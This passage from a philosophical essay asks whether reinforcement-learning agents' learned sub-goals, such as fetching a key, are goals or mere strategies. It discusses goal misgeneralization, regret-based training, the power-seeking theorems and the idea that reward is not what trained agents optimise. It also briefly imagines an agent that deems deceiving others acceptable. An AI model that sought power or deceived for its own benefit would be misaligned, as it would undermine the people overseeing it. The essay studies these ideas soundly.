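More varied training can prevent this kind of persistence. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports similar results from a repeat of the coin experiment, in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them wherever they were.

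The agent needed more examples to learn not to collect surplus keys. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a new version of the task in which most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of test-like mazes in training from 0.001% to 10%. With standard training, the agent kept collecting too many keys until the share reached about 10%.

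They explain this with a simple bound. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training mazes have surplus keys. A policy that fails completely in those mazes and is perfect in the rest loses only 0.01 on average. Real training stops near the best policy, not at it, so it may never remove such a small loss. The same policy could earn a return of 0 in a building full of surplus keys.

Their remedy is to train on the mazes where the agent has the most to gain. They measure this by regret, the difference between the best possible return in a maze and the return the agent gets:

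G = max V − V

If the agent does badly only in mazes with surplus keys, those mazes have the highest regret, and the training method selects them more often. The researchers proved that if a policy's worst regret is within a small amount of the minimum, its return on any mix of mazes is within that same amount of the best return. In most of their experiments, regret-based training worked with a smaller share of mazes like those in the test than standard training needed.

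The main exception was the task with keys and chests. In practice the best possible return is unknown, so the method used the highest return the agent had achieved in each maze. Suppose a maze has three chests, and the agent usually opens one and has never opened more. Its estimated regret is 0 even though it could open two more, so the method gives that maze no priority. One regret-based method did worse than standard training for this reason. When the researchers supplied the true best return, the same method worked at every share above zero that they tested.

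### Motives that outlast their reasons

The psychologist Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that human motives can become independent of the needs they first served. A miser may start saving because he fears poverty and still hoard money long after he is rich. A worker may learn to work carefully to keep his job and still insist on careful work when nobody would notice the difference. Allport held that such a motive belongs to the person's present character, and that it is a mistake to look for the old need behind it.

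The agent with its useless keys resembles the miser, except that its training had ended, so it could not learn from the new mazes. The miser has had years to find out that he has enough. A closer comparison would be to let the agent keep learning in mazes with surplus keys and see how long it kept collecting them. The habit would probably fade, because only chests earn the task reward and detours delay it, though perhaps slowly, since a discount of 0.999 penalizes short delays only slightly.

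Suppose instead that the option has its own sub-goal reward, and someone permanently removes the locked door from the building. The high-level policy would gradually learn to stop choosing "fetch key", but the option would not change. Its value for reaching the key from four steps away would still be 0.729, because its reward never depended on the door. The agent would still have the sub-goal, but the sub-goal would no longer affect its actions.

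The motive would survive and also control behaviour only if the reward for the key helped train the high-level policy. Singh and colleagues designed box-opening agents with this kind of reward. The agents' reward function favoured an open box whether or not it held food, and experience could not change it. Langosco and colleagues make a similar comparison with evolution, which favours having descendants but has produced people who tend to care more about food and love. Allport's miser differs from the box-opening agents because he came to value money during his lifetime, while they had their reward from the start.

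## The argument that learned sub-goals are only strategies

Allport's miser wants money even when he has no use for it. The agent in the building is different. It fetches the key because the treasure is behind a locked door, and it would gradually stop if someone removed the door and let it go on learning. It is tempting to conclude that the key was never one of its goals. The agent had one goal, the treasure, and fetching the key was just its way of getting there. Step by step, the argument is:

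1. A goal, in the proper sense, is something an agent pursues for its own sake.
2. An agent acquires a learned sub-goal, and keeps it, only because it raises the task return.
3. So the agent pursues the sub-goal only as a means.
4. So the sub-goal is a strategy and not a goal.

A critic can dispute the argument's definition of a goal, its claim about why agents acquire and keep sub-goals, or its inference from those reasons to what the agents are pursuing now.

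### Can a means be a goal?

In ordinary speech, a means to an end can also be called a goal. *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, calls such means instrumental goals and gives the example of getting into a car to drive somewhere.

A defender of the argument can reply that this usage is loose, because a means depends on its end. As *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* points out, people who want chocolate don't usually drive to the supermarket if they know it has none. Once we know that someone wants chocolate and believes the supermarket has some, adding that she wants to get to the supermarket tells us little more.

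But a goal that depends on another goal is still a goal while it lasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* discusses how reasons for ends "transmit" to means. A person with a reason to get chocolate therefore has a reason to get to the shop. She can succeed or fail at getting there, and can look for another road if the usual one is closed, even though getting there is only part of her strategy for getting chocolate. Similarly, a strategy for getting the treasure has no sub-goal if it is a fixed list of ten moves, but it does have one if it includes a stage that counts as complete only when the agent has the key.

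The defender might do better to argue that means and ends work differently. According to *Instrumental goals are a different and friendlier kind of thing than terminal goals*, a person whose final goal is to bake a cake wants cocoa powder only within unstated limits. Getting the cocoa mustn't make the other steps much harder, so she wouldn't spend all her money on it and have none left for eggs. If means always come with such limits, we could use the limits to recognise them.

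Many learned sub-goals have no such limits. The "leave the room" option, trained on its own sub-goal reward, took the near exit even though this put the agent further from the treasure. A reward-respecting subtask restores the limits, as long as the bonus for the sub-goal is small. By this standard, some learned sub-goals look like means and others like ends.

*Two notions of a goal* questions whether the phrase "for its own sake" adds anything. It distinguishes target states, which an agent's actions aim to bring about, from success metrics, which an agent uses to represent how valuable a state is. Means and ends are both target states, and the difference between them exists only in agents that can plan. Such agents plausibly include humans but not fruit flies, although fruit flies can learn from reward.

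The Q-learning agent in the building resembles the fruit fly. Its stored values are 0.590 when it has the key and 1.000 when it is next to the treasure, but nothing in its table shows that it wants one thing for the sake of another. If a goal has to be something the agent pursues for its own sake, this agent may have no goals, and the treasure is no more a goal than the key.

### Do agents keep sub-goals only for the return?

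This claim is true of some systems. MODAC increases the reward for a sub-goal only when doing so raises the task return, and HIRO's manager learns to set the targets that earn the most task reward. The claim is false of agents that look for bottlenecks or for skills an observer can tell apart. These agents can acquire their sub-goals before they have found any reward, and would acquire the same ones if there were none. Gershman's proposed agent has no task reward.

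The defender can reply that designers build agents that look for bottlenecks because they expect the resulting options to help with later tasks. That is correct, but it is about the designers' reasons. A school may teach Latin to improve its pupils' grades in other subjects, but a pupil who enjoys Latin isn't necessarily reading it for the grades. The defender can also reply that a high-level policy that trains on the task reward will stop choosing options that don't help. That is correct too, but it explains when an agent uses an option, not whether the agent keeps it. An agent with a "fetch key" option that has its own reward would still have the option after the locked door was gone, even if the high-level policy stopped choosing it.

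Some sub-goals also keep controlling behaviour after they stop being useful, as in the agent that collected keys it had no chests for. The defender can fairly answer that people also keep following strategies that no longer work. An army that prepares for the previous war still has a strategy, though a bad one. A sub-goal that persists in this way no longer helps to increase the return, but that alone doesn't make it a goal.

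Another difficulty is that the task reward may include means as well as ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* notes that reward functions often combine people's final goals with their instrumental ones. Suppose Alice adds a reward of 0.2 for the first time the agent picks up the key. She still wants the agent to get the key only as a means, but picking it up now adds to the return. By the defender's reasoning, getting the key has changed from one of the agent's strategies into one of its goals, even though the best route is the same ten steps as before.

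The defender can point out that the two agents would behave differently if the door were unlocked and there were an eight-step route that missed the key:

| Reward function | Route past the key | Shortcut | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure only | 0.387 | 0.478 | Shortcut |
| Treasure, plus 0.2 for the key | 0.533 | 0.478 | Route past the key |

This is a good reply because it identifies a real difference between wanting the key as a means and wanting it as an end. But it relies on what each agent would do in a new situation, and an agent could pass or fail that test regardless of how or why it acquired the sub-goal.

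### Why the agent learned it and what it is after now

Even if an agent acquired a sub-goal only because it raised the return, the agent may not pursue the sub-goal for the sake of the return. Natural selection favoured people who had children, which helps explain why people want sex. But people who use contraception want sex without having children, so their desire for sex isn't a strategy for having children.

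The objective that a designer uses to select an agent can likewise differ from what the agent aims at. In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not what a trained agent optimises for. *Two notions of a goal* summarises his view as saying that reward explains how an agent came to have its dispositions, but that the agent doesn't typically pursue reward. For example, a switch in the building might give the agent a reward of 1 without any treasure. If the agent has never pressed it, training has strengthened only the behaviour that led to the treasure, so there is no particular reason to expect the agent to go to the switch.

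*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* illustrates the idea with an imaginary planning agent that acts on its desires and a "little demon" that edits those desires to match the reward. If the agent gives an outcome 10 points of desire and the outcome brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desire. Together they form a system that maximises reward, but the agent on its own pursues whatever it currently desires.

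The demon makes changes only when there is a prediction error, which tends to preserve whatever the agent learned to want first. Suppose a child has learned that sweets bring a reward of 1, and later finds out that a certain signal in her brain always accompanies them. Her prediction is already correct, so the error is 1 − 1 = 0. The demon therefore does not make the signal attractive, and she goes on wanting sweets. The essay allows for a weak desire for reward alongside other desires, and suggests that almost all humans have something like it.

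The defender can find support in *Two notions of a goal*, which agrees with Turner that reward is not usually a target state but holds that it is still a success metric. An agent that never stops learning has to decide when to act on its present aims and when to look for better ones. The essay argues that we can explain this trade-off only if the agent is optimising for reward in some sense. It also cites the dominant view in the neuroscience of motivation, that animals weigh their options in a common currency of value. The defender could conclude that a learning agent holds every sub-goal on the condition that the sub-goal keeps bringing reward.

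But a learning agent's pursuit of the treasure is conditional in the same way. If Alice moved the reward from the treasure to a lamp in another room, the agent would eventually stop pursuing the treasure, just as it would stop pursuing the key. If this makes the key merely a means, then the treasure is merely a means too. That leaves only reward as a goal, and the agent doesn't typically aim at reward. The argument was supposed to show that the agent has one goal and a strategy for reaching it, but it implies that the agent has no goal.

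People's desires can also change with experience. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate as unobjectionable, but brain changes that gradually ended a parent's love for their children as very unwelcome. That love isn't a means to something else just because it could change.

An agent that plans with option models still treats the key and the treasure differently. It calculates the key's value from the treasure's, but not the other way round. If the treasure is removed, the key loses its value, but if someone unlocks the door and makes the key unnecessary, the treasure is worth as much as before. This agent pursues the key only as a means because of how it calculates value now. HIRO's worker, by contrast, is rewarded only for getting close to its target and makes no calculation about the task. Whether a sub-goal is only a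 means therefore depends on what happens inside the particular agent and can't be determined from the sub-goal's history.

### The same behaviour without options

The defender can also argue from mathematics, without any claim about learning. Take an agent that chooses among Markov options, and add the option it is running to the description of the state. A state is now a pair, (s, o), and a flat policy can reproduce the agent's behaviour exactly. It picks the next action a, and the option o′ to record in the state, with probability

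[(1 − β) × 1(o′ = o) + β × h(o′ | s)] × π(a | s, o′)

Here β is the probability that the current option ends in state s, h is the high-level policy, and 1(o′ = o) is 1 if the option stays the same and 0 if it changes.

For example, suppose the agent is running option A, which has a 0.25 chance of ending in this state. If it ends, the high-level policy picks A again with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The agent will therefore be running A for its next move with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9, and B with probability 0.1. If A goes left 90% of the time and B goes left 20% of the time, the agent goes left with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. Someone watching only the moves couldn't distinguish a flat policy that uses these numbers from the agent with options. If an option needs memory, such as a count of its steps, the state has to include that as well.

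The defender concludes that the sub-goals were only a convenient way to organise a strategy.

One problem with this conclusion is that the rewritten agent still has to keep track of the option, which is now part of the state. The o in (s, o) records whether the agent is fetching the key or opening the door, and without it the flat policy would sometimes behave differently.

The two agents also match only while nothing about them changes. Compare three agents that take the same ten steps to the treasure today. One is a fixed copy of the policy. Another is a flat agent that continues to learn from the task reward. The last has a "fetch key" option that continues to learn from its own sub-goal reward. Now someone moves the key to a different room:

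| | Fixed copy | Flat agent, still learning | Agent with a rewarded option, still learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treasure is still there | Goes to the old place | Gets no reward until it has found both the key and the treasure | Starts learning the new route the first time it picks up the key |
| The treasure has gone too | Goes to the old place | Gets no reward, so it never learns the new route | Can still learn the new route, while the high-level policy continues to pick the option |

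These agents followed the same strategy, so a difference in strategy can't explain why they now behave differently. The agent with the option has a standard of success for getting the key, and it can improve by that standard when there is no treasure.

The defender can extend the rewriting to cover learning by adding all the agent's stored values to the state, so that the whole learning agent becomes one fixed policy over a vast set of states. Gershman accepts a rewriting of this kind for his own agent. But we could also describe a person's life as a fixed rule that takes everything she has experienced so far and gives her next movement. Her goals wouldn't appear in that rule, but that is no reason to think she has none. The treasure wouldn't appear in the agent's fixed policy either, so a description this general can't show that the treasure is a goal and the key only a strategy.

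### Two ways of writing the same goal

The defender can make this argument more precise with Abel and Ho's proposal that goals, like sentences, have both a form and a meaning. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" have different forms but describe the same event. In reinforcement learning, the reward numbers are the form, and the meaning is how the rewards as a whole rank policies from better to worse. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing by itself. If the treasure gave a reward of 7 instead of 1, every return in the building would be seven times as large and the ranking would stay the same. On this account, the two reward functions express the same goal.

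Abel and Ho apply this to intermediate goals. Their example is a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, tries to beat her previous day's time. If she cares only about improving, her best plan is to repeatedly slow down and speed up again. If she also dislikes getting slower as much as she likes getting faster, the intermediate goal leaves her best plan unchanged. This second version is potential-based shaping, which they describe as a change of form that preserves meaning.

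The defender can argue from this that if a sub-goal leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, it just restates the original goal. If it changes the ranking, the agent has a different goal from the one its designer gave it, and something has gone wrong.

Here is how three policies rank under the task reward, under the task reward with a shaping potential of 0.2 while the agent holds the key, and under a separate sub-goal reward of 1 for getting the key:

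| Policy | Task return | Task return with shaping | Sub-goal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fetch the key and stand still | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |
| Fetch the key and go on to the treasure | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0.729 |

The defender is right that shaping adds no new goal, because it doesn't change the ranking of behaviors. But the sub-goal reward does change it. Under that reward, fetching the key and then standing still ranks as high as going on to the treasure, whereas under the task reward it ranks no higher than never moving. By Abel and Ho's standard, the option's reward therefore expresses a separate goal.

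The whole agent still does what the designer wanted in this case, because the high-level policy starts another option once the agent has the key. The two rankings can therefore differ without anything going wrong. To keep the dilemma, the defender must say that only the whole agent's ranking counts, but the account of form and meaning gives no reason to ignore the parts.

Even goals with the same meaning can differ in ways that matter. Abel and Ho compare eating out less with cooking at home more. The two goals recommend roughly the same behaviour, but the second is a better starting point for planning, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. The goals can also lead to different choices. If a friend offers to cook dinner for a month, someone who only wants to eat in restaurants less often has good reason to accept, while someone who wants to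 cook more has a reason to decline. Two goals may therefore rank policies the same way in one environment and differently in another, so finding out which goal someone has requires a change of circumstances.

### Goals that come from a history of learning

These replies to the defender depend on what an agent would do if things changed. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks at the past instead. He builds on a common view in the philosophy of biology, that a part of an organism has a function if natural selection kept it because of what it does. The heart's function is to pump blood because that is why natural selection kept it. But a heart has no goals, so Butlin asks what else something needs in order to have them.

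Butlin's answer is that having goals depends on how a system learns. The system must learn which outputs to produce in response to its inputs, using information about how its outputs affect later inputs, and this learning must work to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. AlexNet, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, learns from the correct label for each picture. Its output has no effect on which picture comes next, so it can't learn to do one thing in order to make another possible. DQN, a network that plays Atari games, can learn to take an action that earns nothing now but leads to a high score later. Butlin concludes that DQN has goals while AlexNet has only a function.

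This kind of learning does not require a model of the environment. Butlin also counts a method that records the total reward that followed each action and prefers the actions with higher averages, because the total depends on where the action leads. He does not count a program that receives a complete model from its programmer and only calculates the best policy, because it has not learned anything.

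Butlin's view conflicts with the argument from flat policies. Suppose someone records the agent's every move in the building and trains a second network to copy those moves by supervised learning. The copy goes to the key, the door and the treasure exactly as the original does. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its own training was not sensitive to where the moves led. If he is right, two systems with the same policy can differ in whether they have goals, so we can't infer anything about the original agent's goals from an equivalent flat policy.

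Because Butlin's account relies on history, it has awkward implications. Philosophers have imagined a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, and Butlin accepts that it would not immediately be an agent. The sequence models that Kobayashi and colleagues steered with internal sub-goals had learned only to predict experts' moves, so by Butlin's test they had no goals of their own until reinforcement learning began.

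On his account, an agent that learned by reinforcement has, as a whole system, the goal of getting more reward over an episode, while its features have functions. The function of the "fetch key" policy is to get the key, because training preserved the policy for leading to the key. This is close to what the defender wanted, since the agent pursues reward and getting the key is what one part of it is for. His account also leads to a different conclusion about the agent that collected useless keys. That agent is failing at the goal it got from its training, much as a heart fails when it stops pumping properly, and hasn't acquired a goal of collecting keys.

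However, the parts of a hierarchical agent may have goals as well as functions. HIRO's worker learns from its own reward, accounts for how one movement affects the next, and improves its total reward over many steps. Butlin assigns goals to whole systems because they interact with an environment across episodes, but the worker does this too, since it produces every movement the robot makes. If engineers removed the worker from HIRO and let a person set its targets, it would look like a complete agent by Butlin's standard, with the same learning history it had as a part. Butlin's account therefore seems to imply that the worker has the goal of reaching its targets, unless there is some further reason why a part of an agent can't be an agent.

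Butlin doesn't intend his account to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act in a goal-directed way instead of from habit. A sub-goal that fails his test could still be a goal in either of those senses.

### Sub-goals that help with almost any reward

We can also reasonably call a sub-goal a goal if it helps us predict what an agent will do. Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell have suggested that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power, whatever their other goals, while critics have replied that this projects human motives onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tested the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They call an action instrumental to an objective if it helps achieve that objective, and convergently instrumental if it helps with a range of objectives. In many Atari games, staying alive helps an agent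 both finish the game and satisfy its curiosity.

They define the power of a state as the agent's ability to do well from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest return the agent can get from s under a given reward function. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the formula removes because the agent can't control it. The factor in front converts the result to reward per step. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end the agent gets the same reward forever, so its power is the average value of one random reward, 1/2. If it can either stay where it is or move next door and stay there, it can choose the larger of two random rewards, so its power is the average value of the larger one, 2/3.

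The building example shows why this makes some sub-goals useful for most rewards. Suppose the agent could settle permanently in any of ten places, two in front of the locked door and eight behind it, and is patient enough that the length of the journey doesn't matter.

| | Places it can reach | Average reward of the best place |
|---|---|---|
| Without the key | 2 | 0.667 |
| With the key | 10 | 0.909 |

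For 80% of reward functions, the best place is behind the door, so the key is worth fetching. This example shows the symmetry that Turner and colleagues use in their proof. If a reward function makes a place in front of the door the best, swapping the rewards of the two front places with those of two places behind the door gives a reward function that makes going through the door best. The eight places behind the door form four separate pairs, so there are four such swaps, and reward functions that make going through best are four times as common.

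Turner and colleagues mention earlier work in which agents looked for bottlenecks, and they regard bottlenecks as convergently instrumental. This justifies the agents' standard for choosing sub-goals without relying on any one task. But the result concerns agents that act optimally, and counting reward functions doesn't show which ones designers will write. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports that later work has extended the results to some policies that are not optimal and to agents that learn their own goals.

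Someone who doesn't know the agent's reward function can therefore predict its sub-goal more reliably than its final goal. They have an 80% chance of being right if they guess that it will fetch the key, but only a 10% chance if they guess where it will settle. "It is after the key" is the more useful description for this observer, and omitting it because the key is only a means would make their predictions worse.

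The defender can answer that knowing players usually castle early also helps people predict chess games, yet castling is still a strategy. The mathematics also doesn't depend on what happens inside the agent. A flat agent with a table of values would fetch the key for the same 80% of reward functions. Fetching the key is therefore a goal in the sense that an observer can attribute it to the agent to predict behavior, but its usefulness in prediction can't show that the agent represents the key as a target or measures its success by it.

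## What choosing a goal requires

An agent may have the goal of getting the key without having chosen it. A programmer could have written the goal in, or the agent could have had nothing else to pursue.

To see what choosing involves, add a window to the building, through which the agent can reach the treasure in nine steps. Going by the window is worth 0.9⁸, or 0.430, and going by the key is worth 0.387 as before. The agent heads for the window. Whether it chose to depends on five conditions:

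- Alternatives: the agent could have pursued something else. If only one option can start where the agent is, it has nothing to choose.
- Comparison: what the agent picks depends on how the candidates compare. If someone boards up the window, an agent that compares will switch to the key. One that flips a coin will still head for the window half the time.
- Origin: the candidates come from the agent's own learning and not from a designer's list.
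- Revision: the agent can drop what it picked, either partway or the next time it is in the same position.
- Own standard: the measure it uses for comparing is its own. Both 0.430 and 0.387 follow from a reward that Alice wrote.

An agent can meet some of these conditions without the others. A diner who orders soup has chosen it, even though the restaurant wrote the menu. DIAYN's agent, by contrast, learns its own skills but draws one at random. It therefore seems more useful to ask which conditions an agent meets than to look for a single test of choice.

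### Five kinds of agent

| Agent | Alternatives | Comparison | Candidates from its own learning | Revision | Own standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-given options | Yes, where more than one can start | Yes, by task value | No | When an option ends, or sooner with interruption | No |
| Option-critic | Yes | Yes, by task value | Yes, within a fixed number | At stopping points it has learned | No |
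| Director | Yes, about 16.8 million codes | During training, not when it picks | Yes | Every eight steps | No |
| Agents that set practice goals | Yes | Yes, by novelty or learning progress | Partly | When they next pick a goal | No |
| OaK, as proposed | Yes | Yes, by planning | Yes | Yes | No |

An agent with hand-designed options can choose only among those options. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that in the 1999 experiments, the designers had to use their knowledge of the task to supply either complete options or the rewards for training them.

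The option-critic learns its options, but none of them has its own target, so the agent chooses between behaviours that may not be goals. *OneDemo* (2026) notes that the learning rule for the high-level policy is a separate decision, so the designers also decide how the agent learns to choose.

Director has by far the most candidates, and they come from its own experience. Its manager is a trained network that is more likely to pick the kinds of target that led to reward before, so the codes were compared earlier rather than at the moment of picking. Similarly, someone who orders the same dish every week because it was once the best on the menu did choose it, but may be slow to notice a better one.

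CURIOUS compares practice goals using its own record of successes and failures, so two copies with different histories would pick different goals. Its designers supplied the kinds of goal and the rule that it should pursue progress. The playroom agent built its own options, but only for changes in light and sound that its designers had marked as salient.

OaK is the most ambitious of the five. It belongs to a research programme that aims at an intelligence that "poses its own problems", according to Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a 'grand scientific prize'*. That would be a fair description if OaK worked as proposed, because the agent would create its own subtasks and keep the ones that helped it plan. It would also learn a separate step size, the α of Q-learning, for each learned weight, according to Sutton's abstract on the NeurIPS conference's website. The Decoder's *Richard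 Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* lists the reward hypothesis as one of OaK's three core principles, so the agent would pose all its problems to increase a reward that it doesn't set.

### The regress argument

None of these agents has a standard of its own, if that means one it chose. A designer might try to fix this by letting the agent choose its standard too. The regress argument is meant to show that no design could succeed:

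1. To choose between goals, and not just pick one at random, an agent needs a standard for comparing them.
2. To choose that standard, it would need a further standard for comparing standards.
3. It can't make infinitely many choices, so at some point it relies on a standard it didn't choose.
4. In a reinforcement-learning agent, that standard is the reward.
5. So the agent doesn't choose its goals. It only works out what will increase its reward.

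Suppose the agent can adopt either of two standards for its next 1,000 steps, the number of treasures it takes or the number of new squares it visits. Some invented results show the difficulty:

| Standard adopted | Treasures taken | New squares visited |
|---|---|---|
| Treasures | 100 | 20 |
| New squares | 5 | 300 |

Whether the agent compares the two standards by treasures or by new squares, it should adopt the one it used for the comparison. The agent can't tell from the numbers which column to use, so something it hasn't chosen has to determine that.

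Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* makes a related argument about praise and blame. Its example is an agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes. The agent might end up with grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where the cheese is. But it can't "knowingly and competently" select grapes over cheese, and it can't learn to prefer grapes, because the reward determines whether its learning has succeeded. Sripada concludes that if the reward favoured something bad instead of cheese, the agent wouldn't be truly responsible for the bad things it did.

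He considers several ways around the constraint. Making the agent's world larger doesn't change it. An agent that sometimes takes actions its learning doesn't recommend is less predictable but has no more control. A higher-order reward could let the agent select its ordinary reward, but someone has to specify the higher-order reward in advance. MODAC works roughly like this, since it learns its sub-goal rewards by adjusting them to raise a fixed task return.

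Another possible objection is that agents with different rewards might come to agree on what to pursue, just as people with very different opinions can come to agree given enough evidence. Suppose one agent gives the door a 0.2 probability of being locked, and another gives it 0.8. If both then see evidence that is 100 times as likely when the door is locked, their probabilities rise to 0.962 and 0.998. Sripada replies that a starting belief corresponds to a starting value estimate, which experience corrects, and not to the reward. The reward corresponds to the score for accuracy that makes one belief better than another, and evidence doesn't change that score. So an agent rewarded for the treasure and one rewarded for a lamp could agree on every fact about the building and still walk to different rooms.

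### People did not choose their first standards

The first three steps of the regress argument apply equally to people and machines. Nobody chose to dislike pain or to want company, and someone who had would have needed a reason that already mattered to her. If choosing a goal requires having chosen the standard used to choose it, no one has ever chosen a goal.

Sripada accepts that if people are reinforcement-learning agents, they aren't truly responsible for what they do either. He regards whether people are such agents as an open empirical question. The philosopher Galen Strawson reached a similar conclusion without assuming anything about learning. In his Basic Argument, a person is responsible for acting on a desire only if she is responsible for having it.

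One could also conclude that the argument demands too much. In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz accepts a version of Harry Frankfurt's point that a person can't begin to ask how to live unless he already cares about some things. On this view, choice requires an unchosen starting point. This conclusion seems better if we want "choose" to distinguish people who pick their own careers from people whose parents pick for them. But then an unchosen starting point can't show that reinforcement-learning agents don't choose their goals. Someone who thinks that people do and these agents don't has to find another difference between them.

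Being bound to pursue what its reward favours doesn't by itself prevent an agent from choosing its goals. A mother who cares more about her children than about money can't knowingly and competently give them up for a small sum, and few people would say this prevents her from choosing.

"Own" can also mean less than "chosen". Someone's taste in food is her own because it is part of her, even though she never chose it. In this sense, whether a standard is the agent's own depends on where it is located. Sutton and Barto place the task reward in the environment, so the option-critic still lacks a standard of its own. CURIOUS computes learning progress inside the agent, from the agent's record, so its standard might count as its own.

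In a talk, de Font Reaulx questions whether reward is the standard at all, and proposes that minds represent some quantity of basic value as their target, with reward signals serving only as evidence about it. Under this view, called evidentialism, an agent could in principle discount a misleading signal. If a switch in the building gave a reward signal without any treasure, the agent might conclude that the signal was poor evidence. The agent's goals would then depend less on the signals it receives, but the regress would remain, because something would still have to settle what counts as basic value.

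### Aristotle on means and ends

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor, for example, deliberates about how to heal but not about whether to heal. A reinforcement-learning agent seems to fit this description, since it can work out how to reach a treasure but not whether the treasure is worth reaching.

Most modern scholars think Aristotle meant something weaker. The Greek phrase usually translated as "means" is literally closer to "things toward the end", and these scholars argue that such things include working out what the end consists in. They also suggest that the doctor takes healing for granted only while treating a patient, and could have deliberated earlier about whether to become a doctor.

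Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, argues that Aristotle meant it when he wrote that we don't deliberate about ends. She objects that if thinking about what counts as the end is part of thinking about things toward the end, the distinction he relied on disappears. He also insisted that deliberation has to stop somewhere. On her reading, he limited deliberation to practical matters within our power, where we have at least two possible courses of action, and he excluded our ends because they come from nature, which in human beings includes language and politics. Similarly, Sutton and Barto place reward in the environment because the agent can't change it at will.

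For Aristotle, though, deliberation is only one kind of reasoning. Cammack points out that when Aristotle discusses happiness, he uses other verbs, such as "consider", "examine" and "define". A doctor who never deliberates about whether to heal can still ask what health is, and may treat patients differently afterwards. By contrast, the agents in the table can receive their reward, predict it and act to get more of it, but they have no process for examining what it is for.

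*Plans, Planning, and Intention* rejects the separation between ends and means, because a planner simulates the two together. For example, it simulates both getting a drink and the path the arm takes to pick it up, and ranks the outcomes by expected reward. Such planning can therefore explain how someone chooses the drink, but not how she chooses what makes one outcome more rewarding than another.

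### Making a vague end specific

A person can also choose an end by deciding what it consists of. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, separates two things that "toward the end" can mean. A cloak is a means of keeping warm because it causes warmth, while a constituent of an end is something that counts as achieving the end, wholly or in part. Schmidtz's example is someone who wants some exercise. A two-mile run is a constituent of that end because running is itself exercise. "Get some exercise" is too general to act on until she chooses a specific activity. To decide between a run and a stationary bicycle, she might ask which is easier on her knees, or whether the bicycle's noise will bother the neighbours.

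Others have gone further and held that ends are all we choose. Cammack cites Aurel Kolnai's paper "Deliberation is of Ends", from the early 1960s, as an example. Richardson (1994) developed a book-length theory of how people can reason about their final goals, and considered how several people might deliberate about ends together.

A reward function leaves the agent no room for this kind of choice, because it already assigns an exact number to every step. If Alice were unsure whether a silver cup counted as treasure, she would have to decide before the program could run, so she, rather than the agent, would be making the vague goal specific.

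An agent can still have sub-goals that are constituents of its goal. Suppose Alice gives a reward of 1 for lighting each of three lamps. Lighting one lamp is then part of the agent's goal, just as the run is part of the exercise. But the agent discovered that lighting lamps earns reward and had no part in deciding that it would.

This can look like specification, because the agent wanders at first and later pursues something as definite as the key. Wiggins writes of discovering the end as well as specifying it, and on his reading of Aristotle, a bad person's choices reveal his misconceptions about the end. People and agents can therefore both be wrong about what to pursue. But a miser may know exactly what money does and still be wrong to think that a good life consists in having it, whereas an agent that knows which steps bring which rewards can't also be wrong about its task reward.

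The closest thing to a vague reward may be one that Sripada discusses, "do whatever morality requires". An agent with this target might at first think it acceptable to deceive others for its own benefit, then examine that principle and reject it. Sripada objects that an agent could just as well start with "do whatever your selfish interests require", and a moral principle would then have no influence on it. Training an agent on either target also requires a score for each thing it does, and the person or program that supplies the scores is specifying what the target means. An agent that follows written instructions, such as "make the building safe", does have to work out what they mean when it receives them. But if it learned to interpret instructions by training on scores, those scores have already shaped what it will count as safe.

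### Ends that people choose in order to have ends

Specification starts from an end that a person already has. Schmidtz wants to show how someone could rationally choose a new final end. His example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but doesn't know what to do with her life. She decides to become a surgeon and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier aim of settling on a career a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have other ends.

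Schmidtz argues that the reason for choosing an end can differ from the reason for pursuing it, so surgery need not be a mere means to having a career, even if Kate chose it in order to have one. He suggests that a writer might develop a love of writing partly because it will help him get a job, and still want to write after he retires. The idea is not contradictory, but whether people's reasons do change like this is an empirical question.

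The two kinds of end also differ in whether a reason to pursue them remains once the further end is gone. If Kate became a surgeon only for prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to continue. But once she has settled on surgery, she no longer has the aim of settling on a career, and she still has her reasons for being a surgeon. She would have that aim again only if she gave up surgery and wanted something new.

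Some artificial agents already separate choosing a goal from pursuing it. The playroom agent chooses to practise turning on a light because the result is still surprising, but the option it then runs succeeds if the light comes on. HIRO's manager picks a target because of the task reward, while its worker trains only on distance to the target. These agents lack Kate's commitment to what she has chosen. CURIOUS rarely practises a goal it has mastered, because its progress on that goal has stopped, whereas a committed surgeon keeps operating after she becomes good at it.

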